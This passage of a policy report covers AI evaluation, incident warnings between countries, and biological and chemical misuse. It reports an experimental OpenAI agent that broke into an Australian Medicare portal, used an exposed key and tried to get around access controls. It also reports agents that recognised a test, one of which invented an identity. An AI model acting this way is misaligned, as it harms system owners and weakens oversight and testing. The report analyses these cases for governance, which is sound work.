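Both figures are correct. A's is more useful for judging the danger from an attacker who can keep trying, and B's for judging a service that has to work the first time without a browser. If A published the result of every attempt, B could calculate the average for a single attempt, but it would have to rerun the test to work out the browser's effect. The example assumes that nothing can replace the browser. In the cyber exercise, removing a tool made little difference, probably because the remaining tools could do much of the same work.

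### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. In the agent exercise, reviewers of the English results found at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to realise it was in a simulation. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a social security number, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. Unrealistic tools explain many of these cases, but not all.

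If a model recognises a test, the result could change in either direction. The model might be more careful than usual, or it might do something harmful because it believes nobody can get hurt. Evaluators can search the records for comments about being tested, and the Network advises them to report any they find. Finding none proves little, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody has a reliable way to measure such recognition yet.

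If ten institutes run an identical test and something in it reveals to the model that it is being tested, all ten will get the same misleading result, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Partners could reduce this danger by running a common set of tasks for comparison and a second set that each institute designs and keeps private, although the private results would be harder to compare. It would also help to use more realistic tools and, if the developer provides the data, to check test results against the model's behaviour in real use.

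### Accepting another country's results

Mutual recognition could be particularly useful for reliability, because every country that buys a medical chatbot needs to know how often it invents facts.

Recognition usually depends on international standards. China and the United States both participate in the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so Chinese experts can help write testing standards even though China is outside the Network. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that a company has procedures for finding and correcting errors, but its model may still make many of them. ISO/IEC 17025, which covers the competence of testing laboratories in any field, could help governments decide which AI evaluators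 to trust, but neither standard sets a maximum error rate for products such as medical chatbots.

In May 2026 NIST announced that a group in its AI consortium would write "zero drafts" of more specific testing standards. These are thorough preliminary texts that then enter the normal standards process. This could save time, but whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, and the consortium also aims to promote American AI technology. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares the current situation to regulating road safety without agreed crash tests. She proposes linking the Network with the UN's scientific panel. That would give researchers from China and more developing countries some influence over what the institutes measure.

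Chemical safety offers a precedent. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted each other's test data on chemicals, provided that the laboratory followed agreed methods and good laboratory practice. Each government decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. This arrangement would also suit AI, because two countries can agree on how often a chatbot makes mistakes but disagree about how many are acceptable.

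Chatbots are harder to certify than chemicals, though. Before Kenya accepted a Singaporean result on a medical chatbot, for example, it would need to know that Singapore had tested the version that Kenyan hospitals will use, with the same instructions and safeguards. Unlike a chemical, a chatbot can change soon after the test, so the result would need an expiry date and a rule about which updates require a new test. Singapore would also have to test in both Swahili and English. In the language exercise, the two models' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 points within a category, so a good score for one product is weak evidence about another.

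Kenya would also need evidence that the testers were competent and did not depend on the developer's goodwill. It should be able to read the full records, repeat some of the tests and suspend recognition if the results did not match. This would still be much less work for Kenya than testing every product from the beginning.

Even a trusted tester can lose access to models. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's institute before American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. As a result, Anthropic did not let British officials review Claude Mythos 5.1, LBC reported in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report covered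 in Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). In the meantime, a country that relied on British results would have had none for that model.

The Network's exercises largely avoided this problem by using models that anyone could download. An agreement on mutual recognition could not avoid it, because many of the products that hospitals and ministries buy run on closed models. Governments could start by testing the reliability of products already on sale, which testers can buy like any other customer. For tests before release, the developer, and probably also its government, would need to promise access.

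## Warning other countries about serious incidents

Testing before release can't prevent every incident, and some involve unreleased models. When an AI system causes an incident in another country, people there need to know while they can still limit the damage. The warning has to pass through a company and one or two governments, any of which can delay it.

### From discovery to response

A warning starts when somebody at the developer notices that a model has done something it shouldn't have. The developer decides whether the event is serious enough to report, then tells the owner of the affected systems, its own government, or both. If the government is told, its officials decide whether to warn the affected country. Somebody in that country then has to read the warning, check it and get it to the people who can fix the problem.

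Governments first need to decide what counts as an incident. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm, such as injury, a violation of rights, damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. A government that asks only for reports of incidents will miss most early warnings, because an event such as a model breaking into a foreign server without damaging anything is a hazard at most.

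Requiring governments to report every incident would not work. One review of past activity at OpenAI covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If one run in ten million involved trivial unauthorised access, every billion runs would produce 100 notices, and officials would soon stop reading them. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that false alarms reduce a warning system's credibility, while missed incidents let harm build up. Governments therefore need to agree on a notification threshold, the level of seriousness at which one must tell the others.

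The developer is usually best placed to report an incident because it has the records of what its model did, but it also has the most to lose from reporting. Most rules start the reporting deadline when the developer becomes aware of the incident. This is fair to a developer that looks carefully for incidents, but it gives a careless one a later deadline. The report should go to an office with staff on duty, and a short first notice that is corrected later is more useful than a complete account after a month.

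How much a warning can keep secret depends on what the recipient has to do. A ministry needs to know which of its systems the model entered, when, how, and whether it still has access, but not the model's weights or training data. The method of entry is harder to share safely, because attackers could use it until the system's owner repairs the flaw. The owner should get it at once. Other organisations should get it only after the repair, unless they run the same software and are exposed too.

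### The Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI was training an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of its tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics.

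An agent running the model first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a portal where researchers get aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal belongs to the agency Services Australia. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface without a password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages, dates this to between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. There is no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

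Nobody in Australia noticed the breach, and OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face intrusion in July led the company to review earlier runs. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. The government had no formal notice until then, although Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

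The agency's cybersecurity staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They began verifying the claim after the weekend, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and rated the impact "low". That evening they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The offices of the Prime Minister and several other ministers, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. A ministerial adviser had asked that day whether the agency had involved the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

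| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to the email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI may have found the breach some days before 12 August, which would make the first delay a little shorter and the second a little longer. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mostly that the company was slow to tell Australia. He also said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that period. Shortening it would have required better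 monitoring of the model, the portal, or both.

The nine-day delay in Canberra did less harm than one might expect. The technical staff shut the portal four days before the Prime Minister's office heard about the breach, which is roughly the right order. But if the breach had been more serious, the time lost to an unwatched inbox and a weekend could have done serious harm.

The first notice was also wrong, or at least incomplete. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and officials repeated this in a note to their minister on 18 September. Ten days later, the company publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Marles also called the activity on three other Australian sites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, but OpenAI later said its agents had used an exposed access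 key to query a Victorian health reporting system and had tried, unsuccessfully, to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A warning system should be designed for such corrections, with a way to send them to everyone who received the original notice.

Both sides also worried about publicity. On 18 September an adviser noticed that OpenAI was disclosing incidents in other countries and asked whether the company would announce this one. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. That was reasonable while staff were still searching the logs, but a government could use the same arrangement to hide an embarrassing breach.

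OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. It promised a task force with independent Australian experts to work on notification, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes but presents as a decision to require incident reports. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set no rule or start date. Albanese has promised that national standards due by the end of 2026 will specify how companies notify the government, and Head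 Topics expects some protection from penalties for those that report in time. Such protection makes sense because OpenAI found this breach by searching its own records and could have kept quiet.

### What reporting rules require

The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. The framework is voluntary and has 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of which are mandatory for anyone who uses it. It would help governments understand each other's reports. The other rules below have legal force or support a law that does.

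| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | AI incidents, voluntarily | Each country decides | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, once the rules for high-risk systems apply | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law | The authority of the member state where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
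| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, which gives detail to Article 55 | The same | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
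| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A similar list | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

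The Code also asks for updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues and a final report within 60 days after it is resolved. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, which should make companies more candid. It will publish only anonymous summaries.

None of these rules would clearly have produced a warning to Australia. California's definition excludes the breach, because nobody was hurt and no account of the case describes the model deceiving OpenAI. The Code's five-day limit comes closest. If it applied from 12 August, OpenAI had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But the AI Act covers models on the European market, and this was an internal model on an Australian server, so it is debatable whether the limit applied. If it did, the report would still have gone to Brussels. EU national authorities must pass reports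 of serious incidents under Article 73 to the European Commission, but the Act doesn't oblige anyone to warn a government outside the EU. California's law lets the state forward reports to the federal government but doesn't mention foreign governments.

Existing laws therefore cover reporting from a developer to a government, but an agreement between states is needed for that government to warn another. There are two older models for such an agreement.

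### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. By the end of October, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and brought it into force. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and matter for another state's radiological safety. The country responsible must notify the states that may be affected "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, place and nature of the accident. That country must then supply information others need to protect themselves, such as the probable cause, the weather and the measures it has taken. It may mark information as confidential.

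The Convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. Its members must name a contact point that is available at all times. Australia's email inbox was not available at all times. Members may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement is likely to have the same gap for military systems.

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, have a more exact threshold. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event on its territory. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza always requires notice. For other events, officials answer four questions:

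1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. This rule lets officials act on limited information. For example, an unusual illness in a port city can qualify on the second and third questions before anyone has identified the germ or counted the deaths.

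WHO can also act on press reports and other unofficial sources, and ask a government to confirm them within 24 hours. It needed this power for COVID-19, when its office in China learned of the first cluster from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website on 31 December 2019. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. The clear threshold and fixed deadline gave WHO grounds to ask, but did not make the government comply with them.

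### The health questions applied to the Medicare case

Suppose that the same instrument existed for AI and that officials applied it on 12 August, with what OpenAI then knew.

| Step | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is it on the list that always requires notice? | No | A list for AI might include a model that copies itself to outside computers, which did not happen here |
| Serious impact? | No | The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal files, and Australia later rated the impact low |
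| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Nobody had told the agent to break in, and Australia knew of no earlier case |
| Risk of international spread? | Probably yes | A model run by an American company had entered an Australian server, and related activity had reached other sites |
| Risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | No | Nobody was likely to close a border or ban a product over it |

Two answers are yes, so notice would have been due. With 48 hours for the assessment and 24 for the notice, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. However, this result depends on what "spread" means in the third question. If it means that harm is likely to go further, the answer is no, because the run had ended in June and the model was not on sale, and the case would fall below the threshold.

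The analogy fails in part because the Regulations put the duty on the country where the event occurs. A disease outbreak has a location, but this event occurred both where OpenAI was running its model and where the server was. If the server's location determines who has the duty, Australia had to warn others about a breach it had not noticed. A rule for AI would have to put the duty on the developer's country, which could give a warning only if the developer had told it about the incident.

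Doctors and laboratories see an outbreak even if the government wants to hide it, and neighbouring countries can measure fallout from a reactor, as Sweden did. Nothing comparable exposed the Medicare breach, so a state or company that conceals an AI incident is less likely to be found out. Publishing how to get into a server also helps attackers until someone closes the gap, whereas publishing a virus's genetic sequence mostly helps those who make tests and vaccines.

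Mengesha adds that AI incidents lack the clear categories of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, leave less time to react, and don't have decades of practice in handling them to draw on. He proposes that companies and governments file plans in advance for what they would do in a given scenario. These plans would usefully supplement a threshold, because an alert does little good if the recipient has never considered how to respond.

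The four questions need to be rewritten for AI. The question on travel and trade could become "Did a model act outside its authorised limits on someone else's system?", and the question on spread could become "Could the same model or method reach systems in other countries?" With those changes, the Medicare case would qualify on three questions, whereas it is doubtful that it qualifies on two under the current wording.

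### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Warnings matter most between the United States and China, which have the strongest AI developers and are the most likely to mistake each other's accidents for attacks. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The two governments have instead made a commitment that each has described in its own words.

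EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) shows that the two governments describe their AI channel differently. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, presented the new term as agreed by both leaders. China's foreign ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said its subject was the risks and benefits of AI. Both sides planned another exchange in November. The wording could affect the channel's scope, since a Chinese official could say that an ordinary agent on an ordinary server is not super intelligence and needs no alert.

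Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted him as saying the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not list those areas of work. A week later, neither government had published what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

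The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, they pledged more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The White House had not yet issued its account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reviewed the summit. It is unclear whether officials also held the planned exchange as a separate working session. Neither government has announced what would trigger an alert or who the contacts would be.

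The summit's most specific result on AI concerns weapons. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview he described the agreement more narrowly, as a rule that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not. Neither version specifies whether "involved" means approving each strike or switching the system on.

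China has not publicly confirmed either version. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke of preventing security risks and ensuring "that AI remains under human control". Xinhua's report does not mention the military. By contrast, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments published the statement. Until Beijing also publishes the new understanding, it is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

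### What analysts expect of the channel

Analysts disagree on what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would qualify under Triolo's criterion but not under Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

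These views are compatible if the channel has two levels. Technical staff could exchange notices about unauthorised access, which would happen often enough to keep them in practice. Without that practice, the channel might fail the first time it was needed in a disaster. Only cases that threaten lives or nuclear forces would go to the leaders.

Triolo also argues that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. This is an obstacle for the United States, which has no general federal requirement of this kind. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese government server and caused no injury, California's law would probably not require a report, and the US government might have nothing to pass on. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules are aimed mainly at organisations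 whose own networks are affected.

The country receiving a warning also has to believe it. According to EconoTimes' summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche cites the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War as a precedent. But he argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. A government that had deliberately broken into a power company's network might also send an alert blaming a rogue agent. The recipient would therefore want evidence, such as the agent's logs, which the sender may consider secret. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

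A hotline also can't force the other government to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence ministry had declined a call from the American defence secretary. Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, since China believes it can still catch up in AI. But he sees some value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

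Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal for now is a conversation about how the United States and China each see the risks. The two governments could go slightly further by exchanging the names of two duty officers and sending a test message every month, neither of which would require settling anything sensitive. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

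## Preventing biological and chemical misuse

A warning about a biological or chemical attack may come too late for its first victims, so governments gain more by preventing an attack than by warning of one. Treaties already ban both kinds of weapon, but the rules that enforce these bans mostly cover laboratories, factories and materials, while AI mainly affects what people know how to do.

### Where governments can intervene

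Someone who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon needs knowledge, materials and somewhere to work. A government can intervene at each of these points and can still limit the harm after an attack.

| Point | What a government can do | Whether it needs other countries |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Require developers to make models refuse dangerous requests and to block suspicious accounts | Yes: a user can switch to a less careful model |
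| Specialised biological AI tools | Restrict who can use the riskiest tools | Yes: anyone can download a tool that researchers abroad have published |
| Purchases of DNA and chemicals | Require suppliers to check orders and customers | Yes: suppliers ship across borders |
| Laboratory access | License laboratories and vet their staff | Partly: each country can police its own, but a theft or leak can harm others |
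| Detection and response | Monitor diseases, develop vaccines and prepare hospitals | Partly: hospitals are a national matter, but early detection depends on reports from abroad |

Models, tools and purchases therefore each pose a weakest-link problem. Governments can make laboratory rules a condition of research funding, including for work abroad. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the US National Institutes of Health, who counts "international research lacking appropriate oversight" among the categories too risky to pursue.

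Vaccines and prepared hospitals help no matter how an attacker obtained the weapon, and they also help against natural outbreaks. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* calls on the United States to work with industry and other countries on disease surveillance, treatments and methods of tracing an attack to its source. These measures may be the easiest to share, since they reveal little about how to cause harm.

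### How much AI helps

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) cites two surveys of specialised AI tools that learn from biological data and can, for example, design new proteins. In one survey, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both. In the other survey, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards.

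Both surveys describe what is available, not how much harm it is likely to cause. The first rated tools by capability and accessibility, not by cases of misuse. A powerful tool may be useless to someone who can't carry out its designs, but general-purpose agents can now operate some of these tools for people who lack the training. The tools are also improving. Researchers have used AI to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria, not people, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. In a commentary in *Science*, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke wrote that the governance to steer this ability safely does not yet exist.

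The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group of 77 had the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on harmless tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus.

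Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% against 55%) and got further through almost all the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

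The trial makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one, because so few people finished that it would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI would help them.

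Unlike an attacker, the participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, and the models the participants used are now more than a year old. Homeland Security Newswire reports that SecureBio and RAND analysed the transcripts and found that these models often gave wrong advice. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, though novices would still need hands-on practice.

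AI helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests that novices would gain more from AI with practice in using it. The two results don't contradict each other, since answering a question correctly is easier than doing the work. Governments shouldn't treat either result as an estimate of how likely an attack is.

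Developers' own assessments are more up to date. In 2025 several developers added safeguards only as a precaution, but in June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

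A developer can test a model before anyone else and with the safeguards switched off, so the developer's assessment may be the only early evidence a government gets. But the developer is judging its own product against a threshold it wrote. Developers also withhold some results because publishing them could help attackers, and they usually test one system at a time, although an attacker could combine several. Chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones.

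Whether AI mainly helps novices or experts affects which measures governments should choose. A supplier's checks may stop a novice with no plausible reason to order dangerous material, but they are less likely to stop a state programme or a well-funded group with a respectable laboratory. Governments depend more on intelligence and the weapons treaties to counter those threats.

### What the treaties and export controls leave out

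The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons whatever their "origin or method of production", so it already covers a pathogen designed with AI. But it has no body to verify compliance. Negotiations to add verification collapsed in 2001, and the members did not set up a working group on strengthening the Convention until 2022.

In August 2026, that group had ten working days left after using more than 50, according to CBW Events (2026), which reports on the meetings. It is due to report to a review conference in 2027, but its members had not yet chosen dates for the conference. They disagree about whether all verification measures must be legally binding. They also decide by consensus, which CBW Events notes can in effect give each state a veto. In February, the Russian delegation suggested that the discussion was only a "first reading" of the text, and the chair firmly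 rejected this, according to *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (CBW Events, 2026).

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would pioneer an AI-based system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. AI could help analysts find suspicious patterns in purchases or publications. But the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons, so inspectors would still have to visit laboratories, which the Convention gives them no right to do.

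A standing scientific body would be a more modest improvement. IAP, a network of science academies, tested the idea in Trieste in February 2024, when 38 experts from 32 countries examined what AI means for the Convention. They concluded that the Convention's members need a continuous review of AI, because a conference every few years can't keep up with the technology.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is much better equipped than the Biological Weapons Convention. Its Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives declarations from governments and inspects chemical plants. The OPCW held a conference on AI in Rabat in October 2024, then set up a working group of experts. OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) records that the group met in Shanghai in June 2025, which shows that China is willing to host technical work on AI and weapons in a forum it belongs to. The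 group's final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March. The experts considered what AI makes newly possible, how to recognise misuse, and how the OPCW could use AI in its own work.

The International AI Safety Report is advisory, and the Chemical Weapons Convention places no specific duties on AI developers. The Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including newly invented ones, but routine inspections rely on lists of known chemicals. An AI tool can suggest a compound that is on no list, and there is no physical evidence for inspectors to find until somebody tries to make it.

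The Australia Group, an informal arrangement of 42 countries and the EU, coordinates export controls. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens, equipment and related technology, and each requires export licences for them under its own law. If one member refuses an export, the others are expected to consult it before they approve a similar one. This makes it harder for a buyer to get around a refusal by trying another member, but China and Russia are not in the group. The lists also generally exempt information that is already public. Licences can therefore control the sale of a machine or a secret design, but not an AI tool that a university has put online for anyone to download.

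### Rules for DNA suppliers

Many laboratories order custom-made DNA from companies. Since the mid-2000s, some of these companies have compared orders with lists of dangerous sequences and checked who the customer is. Gammack, who heads a DNA company that screens its orders, points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that checks cost money and delay sales, so a competitor that skips them may win the order.

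The rules in late 2026 differ widely:

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers | Issued on 5 November 2026, with full effect from October 2027 |
| European Union | The European Commission included screening in its proposed biotechnology law | Not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it |
| United Kingdom | Guidance on screening orders and customers | Voluntary, issued in October 2024 |
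| China | The Biosecurity Law requires buyers to register listed equipment and biological agents | In force since 2021, but the law itself does not require suppliers to screen DNA orders |

ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, counts the Commission's proposal as international progress because it is part of a law that the EU is under pressure to pass. Voluntary screening also extends across borders through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members include GenScript, a large supplier with factories in China.

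The new American policy is the strictest of the four. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers must use screening software that NIST has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

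But the policy does not cover private buyers, and a future president can change it. NTI, which campaigns for a broader law, notes that NIST's work depends on available funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports objections from two American experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says the policy leaves out machines that laboratories already own. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could split purchases among several suppliers, none of which would see them all. To detect this, suppliers, or the authorities they report to, would have to compare suspicious orders, including those from abroad.

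Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other companies pay for, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes. If the bills don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

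American screening rules could affect other countries without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This seems plausible for large exporters, but a supplier that sells only at home, or only to private customers, has no such reason to screen.

The funder Sentinel Bio, which also helped pay for the trial by Hong and colleagues, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, the goals could be met with only about 72% of all suppliers catching such orders. The funder therefore also wants to keep attackers from learning which suppliers might miss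 them. Secrecy may delay an attacker, but it is a weak substitute for getting the remaining suppliers to screen, particularly if the attacker can keep trying.

### How companies repaired their screening software

Most screening software looks for similarities to known threats, and AI can design proteins that resemble those threats less closely. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers, tested this entirely on computers in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. They found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that suppliers used.

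The researchers treated this as security experts treat a newly discovered software flaw. Before publishing, they told the US government and the makers of the screening software. They worked with the makers on an update, which then went to the suppliers that used the software. The updated tools caught an average of about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The researchers kept the sensitive details out of the article, and an international biosecurity organisation, IBBIS, decides which scientists may see them.

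The fix spread quickly because many suppliers rely on a few software makers. One capable team could therefore improve protection in several countries without a treaty. But the update did nothing about suppliers that don't screen, and about 3% of the most worrying designs still got through. Nobody made the proteins for the study, so the 3% figure rests on predictions of which ones would work. The fix depended on researchers choosing to warn the right people. Governments could make this process more reliable by naming a contact for such reports in each country and requiring certified suppliers to install updates within a fixed time.

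### Adding AI to existing regimes or creating a new one

The main advantage of the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions is that almost every country belongs to them, including the United States, China and Russia. Their bans already cover weapons made with AI's help, so governments don't need a new one. At the Biological Weapons Convention's 2027 review conference, governments could agree that each member's duty to prevent biological weapons includes overseeing DNA suppliers and the riskiest AI tools. This would require consensus but not an amendment. Without inspectors, though, the agreement might change little.

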